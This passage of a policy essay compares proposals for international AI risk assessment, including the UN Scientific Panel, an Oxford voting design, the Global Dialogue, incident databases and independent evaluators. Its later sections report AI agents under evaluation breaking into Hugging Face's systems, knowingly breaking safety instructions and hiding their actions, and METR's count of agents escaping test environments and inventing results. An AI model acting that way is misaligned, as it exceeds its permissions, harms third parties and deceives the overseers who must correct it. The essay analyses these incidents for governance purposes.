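The OECD site's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* shows how much AI differs from climate science in this respect. Industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while academia produced 15. A review of major developers found that they published almost nothing about the effects of their systems. The share of people with new AI doctorates who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022. A panel may therefore need company staff to interpret the evidence as well as supply it, which would bring back the conflicts of interest that the neutral design was meant to avoid.

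Suleyman and Schmidt anticipated the problem. They hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies report to it, even before any law required them to. If companies refused, the panel would still collect all publicly available information in one place.

So far, neither existing assessment has fulfilled the hope that developers would trust a neutral panel enough to open their records to it. The UN Scientific Panel has had less than a year to earn that trust. The International AI Safety Report is a better test, because leading developers have reviewed its drafts but have not opened their records to its writers. A company can approve of a neutral panel and still see no reason to share anything that might embarrass it. The United Nations preliminary report contrasts AI with medicines and aircraft, which have standardised independent assessment, and says that assurance about AI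 safety largely depends on "developer goodwill".

Suleyman and colleagues promised to protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would share information in detail. But readers could not check conclusions that rely on confidential data, and the panel's authority depends on their being able to do so. Proposals for incident reports and independent testing are meant to avoid this problem by producing evidence that the panel can cite openly.

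### Clear evidence may come too late

The remaining objection comes from the evidence dilemma, and it would apply even to a panel that worked quickly and had access to all the existing evidence. Bengio said at the press conference that research on AI and jobs usually takes a year or two, during which the systems change.

Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no record of the catastrophes that AI risk models describe, so these models can't be checked the way an insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods. They add that waiting for such a record would defeat the purpose of the models.

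Supporters of assessment alone have a partial answer, which is that a panel can report before it is certain. It can describe early signs and several plausible futures, and explain how strong the evidence is for each. Bengio said that governments and companies need to make decisions that hold up whichever future occurs.

Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That depends on how people weigh a needless restriction against a preventable disaster, so in Bengio's terms it is a preference. A panel that declines to state preferences cannot make this decision, however good its reports become. This is therefore the strongest reason for wanting more than reports. It supports giving someone the task of agreeing in advance what governments will do when particular warning signs appear, but it does not show that the scientific panel should do this.

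### Opposition to any panel

Other critics reject even an IPCC-style assessment panel. After Schmidt promoted the idea at a forum in Washington, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, issued a statement titled *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, James Broughel argued that bodies like the IPCC push scientists into "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics. He also cited criticism of IPCC reports as too pessimistic. His colleague Jessica Melugin made a related complaint for Fox News, that the IPCC politicises science by letting government representatives craft its final reports. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) blamed the experts themselves for some of the most outlandish claims about AI, and concluded that a panel of them would be neither objective nor impartial.

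Melugin's complaint does not apply to either of the existing AI assessments, because governments do not approve their text. The worry about false consensus is harder to dismiss. The UN Scientific Panel's mandate already covers disagreements as well as consensus, which supports Tucker and colleagues' proposal that the panel show where its members differ. But the worry is a weaker reason to have no panel, because without one, politicians would still take advice from AI experts and would have less chance to find out how representative those experts were.

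In CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, Broughel also warned that a panel could end up approving frontier models before they reach the market. He saw a foundation for this in the Bletchley agreement, under which eight companies would test their most advanced models with government supervision.

The 2023 proposal gives him some support, because it describes fact-finding as a first stage. But governments and companies made the Bletchley agreement without any panel. At the July 2026 press conference, the Al Jazeera reporter said that the US government had taken away two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had reinstated them only the night before. The US had voted against the UN Scientific Panel five months earlier. Governments that want to control the release of AI models evidently do not need an international assessment first.

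The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, was more doubtful than hostile. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) gave the UN some credit for achieving cooperation at all, and then listed four weaknesses:

- Bodies that work by consensus are too slow for a technology that changes quickly, and for sudden crises.
- The UN cannot enforce anything, so its resolutions would mean little if the United States or China stayed out.
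- Funding depends on member states, above all the United States, and unpaid work is hard for experts from poorer countries.
- The initiative mixes research on safety with the aim of spreading AI's benefits more fairly.

The Panel has since answered part of the first point by publishing a report four months after its first meeting, although nobody has yet seen it respond to a crisis. The lack of enforcement limits what assessment can achieve, and it is hard to reconcile with CEI's fear that a panel would lead to control of the market. Both objections could be right only if governments later gave the Panel, or a successor, powers it now lacks.

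The charge of mixed aims has some basis. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that China urged the members to make capacity-building a "core issue" in their work. But the Panel can study who benefits from AI without running a programme to change who does. The finding that AI works badly in most languages depends on evidence as much as a finding about cyberattacks does. Mixing the two aims would become a problem if the Panel chose or softened its findings to help one of them.

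### Whether consensus exaggerates risk or hides it

CEI's critics expect a panel to exaggerate the risks of AI, while Jackson and colleagues worry that it would understate them. They write that the need for consensus has left the IPCC open to pressure from governments with an interest in low estimates of risk, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change. They expect an AI panel to face similar pressure, because frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe.

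They do not work through a climate example, so their account of the IPCC needs more support. Ressa's description of the UN Scientific Panel, however, fits their concern. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government that reads such a report as a best estimate will prepare for too little.

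Jackson and colleagues favour several risk models, built independently on different assumptions, over a single agreed one. This would help with errors in both directions. Readers can be more confident where the models converge, and can see which assumptions matter most where they diverge. A panel that published the whole range would have less need to negotiate a single number, and both sceptics and pessimists could find their own view in the report.

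It would not remove the pressure itself. The workshop participants saw a likely trade-off, in which broad participation makes a body more legitimate but gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure, while a small group of specialists works better but may struggle to win trust or get information. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a problem of political design at least as much as a technical one.

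## Adding a role for governments

Governments could take part in a scientific panel's assessment of AI, as they do at the IPCC, by helping to choose the experts and approving the text. Or they could leave the assessment to the experts and meet in a separate forum to decide how to respond. When UN members negotiated the Scientific Panel in 2025, they argued about giving governments a role in the assessment and mostly dropped the idea. They created a separate forum, the Global Dialogue, but gave it little power to make decisions.

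### The Oxford design

The negotiators' first draft, from March 2025, had two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people who served in a personal capacity. A month later Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving the 40 advisory seats to states. Their design, from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, works as follows:

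1. The General Assembly elects 40 states to an advisory council for three years.
2. The Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry, and the council approves the list.
3. The experts appoint four working groups, which cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Up to three people in each group may have ties to industry or civil society. The groups publish reports every six months, and extra ones when something urgent comes up.
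4. The expert committee combines these into an annual report. It works by consensus and includes every credible position on a disputed point.
5. The council reviews the annual report. Any member state can add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording takes a two-thirds majority. So does approving the whole report, if the council cannot reach consensus.

If all 40 members take part, a motion needs 27 votes to reach two-thirds, so 14 members can defeat it.

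| | IPCC | Oxford design |
|---|---|---|
| Governments taking part in approval | 195 | 40 |
| Needed to change the experts' wording | Consensus of all | 27 |
| Enough to block a change | 1 that will not give way | 14 |
| Enough to hold up the whole text | 1 that will not give way | 14 |

At the IPCC, one determined objector can keep a disputed sentence out of the summary, whereas in the Oxford design the experts' sentence stays in unless 27 states vote to change it. A government that can't gather those votes can only record its dissent, much as a state can enter a reservation to one paragraph of a treaty.

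Morse and colleagues chose voting because an annual report leaves no time for IPCC-style consensus. They point to precedents in other technical fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-state board approves safety standards, and the International Civil Aviation Organization's 36-state council appoints its expert body.

The vote on the whole report is the weak point. Fourteen states could not pass an amendment by themselves, but they could delay the annual summary by withholding approval until the others agreed to the change they wanted. The damage would be limited, because the working groups publish most of the underlying evidence in their own reports, which do not need the council's approval.

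The distribution of seats matters too. The developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN includes 134 of the UN's 193 members, or about 69%. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc would hold about 28 seats and could rewrite the report without a vote from anyone else. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each region and filling the rest by open election, with a "norm" of including the leading AI countries, which is weaker than a rule. However, the bloc does not always vote together, and its members are on both sides of the IPCC's dispute over dates.

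### The negotiation over independence

The UN did not adopt the Oxford design. The final resolution kept the number 40 but merged the two tiers into one panel of experts, with no council of states above it.

Tony Oweke represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, which published his account of the talks in June 2026. He reports that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel guidance on administration and governance, and a bigger part in nominating the experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke was not neutral, and "tenuous" is how a negotiator would describe a request he thought modest. His account still shows that the demand for a government role came from the countries with the least influence over AI companies.

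Under one of the two drafts from June 2025, the UN General Assembly would only have encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and the Panel's co-chairs would have briefed governments once a year. The final resolution requires disclosure and allows two briefings a year. Both drafts provided for "due consideration" of nominations from states and from others, but the resolution mentions only those from states. Governments gained more chances to question the Panel and slightly more influence over who its members are, but they have no say over what it writes.

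Independence from technology companies was much less contentious. Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself because, according to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds. He writes that states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. They got only part of what they wanted, because the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that the office coordinates the secretariat, with members from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO.

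Maria Ressa gave governments a different explanation of the dispute when she and Yoshua Bengio briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. She said independence was contentious because the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build, cannot inspect and does not control (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). This is a good argument for keeping companies at a distance but a weaker one for keeping governments out, since many of these countries can influence how the world assesses AI only if governments take part.

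### How the Panel works without published rules

At the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. UN members could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel. Oweke writes that they settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency" and left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to work out the procedure.

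The Panel does not appear to have published formal rules of procedure since then, but Bengio described its working methods at the United Nations briefing. Members ranked the seven topics and joined the working group where they thought they could contribute most. They could read all the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept the work on schedule but had no additional say over the content.

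The whole Panel met every week. After meeting in Madrid in April, members also set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions about the text, with at least one volunteer from each working group. Any member could join its weekly meetings. Bengio said the Panel might later create a way to consult outside experts.

These arrangements open the work to all 40 members, but an outsider cannot tell from them what happens if five members reject a finding. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the Panel to explain what threshold counts as consensus and how it handles minority views.

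They also thought it unclear whether states filter the Panel's reports, as states do with the IPCC's summaries. States do not seem to. The United Nations says the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the Panel's members say in the United Nations preliminary report that they "exercised full discretion" over its content.

### The Global Dialogue

The resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue, which the UN General Assembly described as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share lessons. Its subjects include safe AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of countries' rules. It meets for up to two days a year alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and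 one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

A week before the Dialogue's first session, António Guterres said that it would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to the United Nations transcript. The format makes that difficult. At the June briefing, the General Assembly limited each country to three minutes. If all 193 member states spoke for that long at the Dialogue, their statements would take nearly ten hours, or most of two working days.

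The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, call it the first international AI forum where all 193 states sat at the same table alongside companies, researchers and civil society. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in over the previous six months. The discussions covered four themes:

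- AI's opportunities and implications
- the divide between countries with and without AI
- safe and trustworthy systems
- human rights and human oversight

The Panel presented its preliminary report. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative stressed that governments need trustworthy, independent science, and warned them not to compete by lowering their standards.

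The resolution calls only for a non-binding co-chairs' summary from Geneva, so the meeting was never meant to produce a negotiated agreement. López and Tammsaar said that success would require practical implementation, not just new declarations.

Tanner and colleagues report that people who discussed the session at a closed meeting later that month had mixed but fairly positive views of it. Several were optimistic because the Panel's report had widened the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. More than one thought that governments of the Global South had their first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next, given the change of leadership at the UN and the state of relations between the major powers.

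The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies.

One of the earlier drafts, from June 2025, was more ambitious. It would have had the UN General Assembly appoint two facilitators to prepare a resolution on AI governance, for adoption before the review. The resolution would not have been legally binding, but governments would have had to negotiate a text and then accept it or openly oppose it. "Common understandings", by contrast, could mean anything from a detailed agreement to a list of topics.

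The UN General Assembly decided to hold the Dialogue every year, but it named venues only for 2026 and 2027, and it may reconsider both the Dialogue and the Panel at the review. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues quote thought that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, but the resolution does not definitely set that limit. A weak result in New York would give sceptical governments a reason to end the Dialogue after that session.

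Nearly every state has joined the 1992 climate convention, and its members can adopt further agreements at their annual conferences. In 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set legally binding emission targets for developed countries. In 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Each agreement binds only the states that ratify it.

The conferences have this power because of the treaty, and the Dialogue is not based on one. Longer sessions or more determined co-chairs would not enable it to adopt a binding text. The General Assembly could set up a separate committee to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the climate in 1990, but the 2025 resolution does not provide for one.

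### What government approval buys

Oweke warns that too much government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The IPCC provides the best evidence that involvement brings influence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that once governments have endorsed an IPCC summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the climate talks. He cites research that calls this a "perceived binding force". Delegates can still argue over who should cut emissions and by how much, but they can't as easily reject a scientific statement their own government accepted.

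Governments may still reject an assessment that they had a role in, however. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts assessed the world's agricultural knowledge and criticised industrial farming. Governments had a role in that assessment and met in Johannesburg in 2008 to approve it, but United Nations University reports that the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result.

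A scientific body does not always need this kind of approval to be influential. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, consists of 31 states that nominate scientists to evaluate the evidence. It sets no standards, but United Nations University credits it with fundamentally shaping radiation safety worldwide. Its findings matter because other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, already have the job of setting standards and use the findings to write them.

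The evidence that government involvement makes reports less candid is suggestive but not strong. Hughes found that governments had reworded and removed passages during the IPCC's line-by-line approval. United Nations University is more cautious, writing that government involvement "may shape what is emphasized or softened" in IPCC summaries and "may" constrain some framings at IPBES, which deals with sensitive subjects such as land rights. These warnings are reasonable, but they do not measure how much candour the reports lost.

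Scientists also lose some candour when they have to agree among themselves. Bommasani notes that IPCC authors often focus on expected outcomes they can quantify, because those are easiest to agree on, and that this can obscure extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Ressa's description of the Panel's report as a floor for its concern suggests the same effect, even though no government voted on the text. Removing governments from the process therefore removes only part of the pressure to be cautious.

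Even so, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can be blunt. In September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief stated that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control such systems, and that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The United States, which had voted against the Panel's appointment, would probably not have agreed to that sentence in a line-by-line session. But the brief concerned something that had already happened and did not predict a severe loss of control, and experts may find it easier to be direct about an incident than about a forecast.

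Government approval is most valuable when negotiators need an agreed set of facts that nobody can reopen. No such negotiation exists for AI yet, so giving states control over the Panel's wording now could make its reports somewhat less candid and would achieve little. If the New York consultations led to serious bargaining, the case for approval would be stronger. The Oxford design would then be a better model than the IPCC's rule because it keeps disagreement visible, though a major AI power could still footnote the findings it disliked and then refuse to negotiate on them. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment suggested another way to ease the tension between candour and government approval, with two separate assessments, one of them under the UN.

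### Consensus without governments

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, would leave governments out and have AI researchers form a consensus at NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference. In his account, researchers produce evidence and the writers of the International AI Safety Report bring it together, but somebody still has to establish what the field as a whole agrees on. He thought nobody was doing this when he wrote the proposal, before the UN formed its Panel.

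He favours NeurIPS because it already brings the researchers together and has a reputation that policymakers would respect. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He considers the international AI summits too political for the purpose. At one in 2023, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for attention to the "full spectrum" of AI risk. Her successor, J.D. Vance, said at another in 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

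Bommasani proposes starting with cheap pilots. A standing working group would meet throughout the year and report at the NeurIPS conference. For one year, NeurIPS would also invite papers that survey scientists' views, analyse conflicting studies or develop methods for reaching agreement. The conference would hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after to find out how much they agree.

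One of his test questions is which evaluations of AI models are good enough to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of some powerful models to use evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what that is. They could compare how valid and reliable the available evaluations are and what they cost to run. Policymakers would still decide how much expense to impose on companies.

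Bommasani expects some researchers to object that NeurIPS should not deal with policy. He answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he has chosen questions that depend on technical expertise. He expects others to object that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027 and others regard it as a normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure what AI systems do now.

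Bommasani's answer on conflicts of interest is less convincing. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that industry has a presence in its leadership, but he thinks it can manage this much as it handles conflicts in peer review. A conference can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but this remedy is harder to apply to the AI research community as a whole, since companies with an interest in the conclusion fund much of the field.

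The proposal also omits the deliberate involvement of governments to secure their support, which Bommasani himself credits for the IPCC's impact. A ministry in a country with few AI researchers would have no part in the process and little reason to accept the result. This matters less for the narrow questions he wants to begin with. A regulator deciding which tests meet a legal standard needs a competent answer, and can use one from NeurIPS without any other government's approval.

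## Adding incident reports, model testing and joint research

A panel that reads only published work misses much of the important information about AI. Companies keep many failures private, outside testers often need a company's permission to describe what they found, and some experiments never happen because nobody with enough computing power has a reason to run them.

Several proposals would fill these gaps by producing evidence for a panel to cite. Collecting reports of past incidents would cost the least, testing models would cost more, and a joint international laboratory would cost the most. A separate body can do the work in each case, so the panel would have no results of its own to defend.

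The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face makes the proposals easier to compare. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills carried out the breach, and no person directed the individual steps.

### What the UN Scientific Panel could find out

Hugging Face announced an intrusion in mid-July and said it suspected an AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The UN Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief two months later, on 21 September. At the IPCC, the first round of expert comments alone normally takes eight weeks.

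In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a goal that conflicted with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found that all three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. It said the immediate lesson was that OpenAI's evaluation had lacked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

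The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but did not recommend any of them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws its evidence from disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had published its own findings on 26 August. METR's investigation came out the same day, less than four weeks before the brief.

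METR's investigation was the closest thing to an independent account of what happened inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and agreed seven questions with them, one of which it had asked them to add. They were free to describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their text. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

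Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares METR's requirements with what the three investigators had.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two models, but not the one behind about 95% of the agents |
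| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of it | Neither, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The scope also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. A panel needs answers to both questions to judge how worried to be.

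The investigators also had too much data to read, so they had an OpenAI model do much of the reading, and that model was one of the two involved in the breach. They caught it making errors, and although they had not caught it lying, they were not confident that they would have noticed. The Panel therefore depended on OpenAI for both the company's own account and the material behind the independent account.

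Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel drew the wrong lesson. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the breach was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. In their view, the Panel shifted the blame from the company to its product by focusing on the agents' goals. They would rely on legal liability, which does not require settling the argument about catastrophic risk first.

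The Panel did address the company's part, treating neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It also discussed liability, but mostly raised hard questions, such as how to prove causation and who would pay for losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as proof of a motive, since the Panel did write that some agents "willingly took the risk" of failing for the good of the group. But the break-in happened whatever the reasoning meant. A court would also need to know what OpenAI knew and which safeguards were running, so the critics have as much reason as the Panel to want better access to evidence.

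### Collecting incidents

The Global AI Observatory is an early proposal for gathering such evidence routinely. Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, designed it with colleagues from several universities and research groups before the UN had a panel on AI. Like the IPCC, it would serve governments but leave the main work to scientists. It would have to move much faster. Mulgan and Siddarth give it six tasks:

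- keep a standard database of incidents, covering both the misuse of algorithms in welfare systems and the use of AI to create pathogens
- keep a register of the most important AI systems, and set rules for letting outsiders examine them
- gather basic facts about AI, such as spending, location and uses
- run working groups on its effects in fields such as jobs, education and health care
- offer governments policy options and model laws
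- publish an annual report with forecasts and scenarios

In *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues give a shorter version that omits the basic facts and the policy options. This fits better with their promise to leave prescription to governments. Each incident record would include the system's purpose and uses, and how its developer trained and evaluated it. The register would prioritize the systems that affect the most people, are used for the most hours and carry the highest stakes.

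The observatory would get some of its information from governments, businesses and bodies such as the OECD, which already track parts of the field. It would also take contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and would encourage whistleblowers. Its members, including governments, scientific bodies and universities, would nominate the experts.

The UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report now provide the kind of annual reporting Mulgan and his colleagues wanted, so today the observatory would add only the database and the register. The register would have missed the July breach. It would rank systems by how many people they affect, and according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI described the main model involved as a research model that it did not intend for production.

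The database would have been more useful, but only if people filed reports. Mulgan and his colleagues hope to get around corporate secrecy by offering whistleblowers incentives like those the US government offers. The best-known American scheme, for financial fraud, pays informants a share of the penalties the regulator collects. An observatory that cannot fine anyone would need another source of money, and it could not protect employees whose company sued them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

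The OECD is the most likely host for shared reporting. At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical infrastructure for frontier AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). By then, 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted reports under the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. These reports describe how an organisation manages risk in general, not particular failures. The next stage would be to share information about failures and near misses, which could eventually lead to an international AI incident response centre.

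The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news reports. It can record a breach that the victim announces, as Hugging Face did, but it has little chance of finding the kind of failure that METR described in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR extensive non-public information for that report, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and some had invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

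Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the July breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Three developers had therefore experienced the same kind of failure, which an outsider could not have known in June. The UN Scientific Panel wrote in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is the best argument for a shared database, and it applies even if every company is honest.

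But a company can report only what it notices. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but not who. A response centre that took reports from victims as well as developers might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's models sooner. Beyond a database, it would have needed staff on call and the right to question companies.

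Liability and reporting can also conflict. Aviation authorities get pilots to report near misses partly by limiting their own use of the reports to punish pilots. An AI company that expects a lawsuit has reason to write less down and disclose late. Governments could protect the reports and still let victims sue on other evidence, but they would have to decide this before asking companies to report. A company is unlikely to volunteer a failure without knowing who may use the report against it.

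### Testing models

Incident reports describe failures that have already happened. Model testing can reveal a dangerous ability before it causes a failure, but the value of a test to a panel depends on who gives the tester access to the model, who pays and how much the tester may publish.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, October 2023) proposed an organisation to coordinate testing. It described developers, evaluators and regulators as all having to deal with one another separately. Twenty organisations would need 190 links to deal with one another directly, for example, but only 20 to deal with a central body. The consortium would decide which evaluations mattered most, assign them to accredited evaluators, and use the results to write standards.

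Only a few groups did this work at the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a non-exhaustive list of six outside evaluators of frontier AI. Only one of the six, the Alignment Research Center, had AI developers among its named partners, and its evaluation team later became METR. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also thought that outside evaluators who worked with the leading companies looked only at extreme risks and neglected other large-scale harms.

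The developers would belong to the consortium alongside the evaluators and, as members, would grant access to their own models. The plan was to seek funding once there was a final proposal. The proposal also aimed to lower the barriers that stopped evaluators from publishing what they knew. Membership would give companies a reason to cooperate, but also a say in the body that oversees their evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted to solve the evaluators' lack of independence, among other problems, and it is hard to see how a consortium that includes the developers would do so.

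Governments instead set up their own AI safety institutes. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the UK, the US, Japan and Canada had them by mid-2024, and the institutes had begun to sign bilateral agreements. In November 2024 the US hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes, whose ten founding members included Kenya, Singapore and the EU. South-East Asian countries have since created a regional AI safety network, which Malaysia promoted when it chaired their association, ASEAN, in 2025.

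Taxpayers fund the institutes, so they don't have to please developers to keep their funding, but they still need developers' cooperation. Chatham House noted that leading companies had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but doubted that the promises would mean much without regulation to back them. The UN Scientific Panel found in 2026 that government experts still mostly see the results companies choose to share. Even so, institutes can publish useful findings, such as the UK institute's figures on how long testers need to defeat a model's safeguards.

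A network lets institutes compare methods and divide up work, but it does not by itself give one member access to a model that a company has opened only to another. This limit matters most to the smaller members, which have little to offer a developer in return for access.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would take control of the terms of evaluation away from AI companies. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. At present, companies mostly invite or hire their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over what the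 evaluators may publish.

Under their design, access would work as follows:

1. The IVO writes a plan before it tests anything. The plan states the question, the version of the system and the evidence the IVO needs.
2. An oversight body decides whether the request is proportionate.
3. If the company objects, it has to offer an alternative. An arbitration authority then makes a binding decision.
4. If the evidence still does not arrive, the IVO reports what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid result, so a company cannot pass by withholding information.

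A law would require the companies to pay into a common fund, but a separate administrator would select the IVO and pay it. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis to show the risk of letting companies choose. A bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could take them to another, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. American drug companies, by contrast, have paid fees towards the regulator's review of their products since 1992, but cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

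How much of a report people could see would depend on who they were:

- The company and the oversight body would receive everything. So would a regulator or court, if the company had something to correct.
- Anyone settling a dispute would receive the parts that bear on it.
- A developer and a business that uses its model would each receive the findings about their own systems.
- Policymakers and standards bodies would receive anonymous findings from many evaluations combined.
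- The public would receive a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

An international panel would presumably see only the combined findings and the public statements. From these it could tell whether a type of failure was becoming more common across the industry, which nobody outside the companies can do now. Reconstructing a serious case would require more detail, so something like METR's investigation would still be necessary after a breach.

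The design depends on a legislature that can compel payment and enforce an arbitrator's decision. No international legislature has these powers, but individual countries can start. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that gives IVOs an official status but doesn't require anyone to use them, and Connecticut will try out up to five. A bill in the US Congress would require assessments of very large developers every six months. Since many of the leading companies are American, such laws could make a lot of evidence available to the rest of the world. They would produce little evidence about Chinese models, so a panel would also need similar laws in China or inspections under a treaty.

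Good evaluators are also scarce. Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified people often share friends, former employers and views about risk with the staff they would examine, and that no institution yet certifies evaluators or their methods. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest here. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory fund would bring their field a good deal of money, though their argument about rating agencies holds despite that interest.

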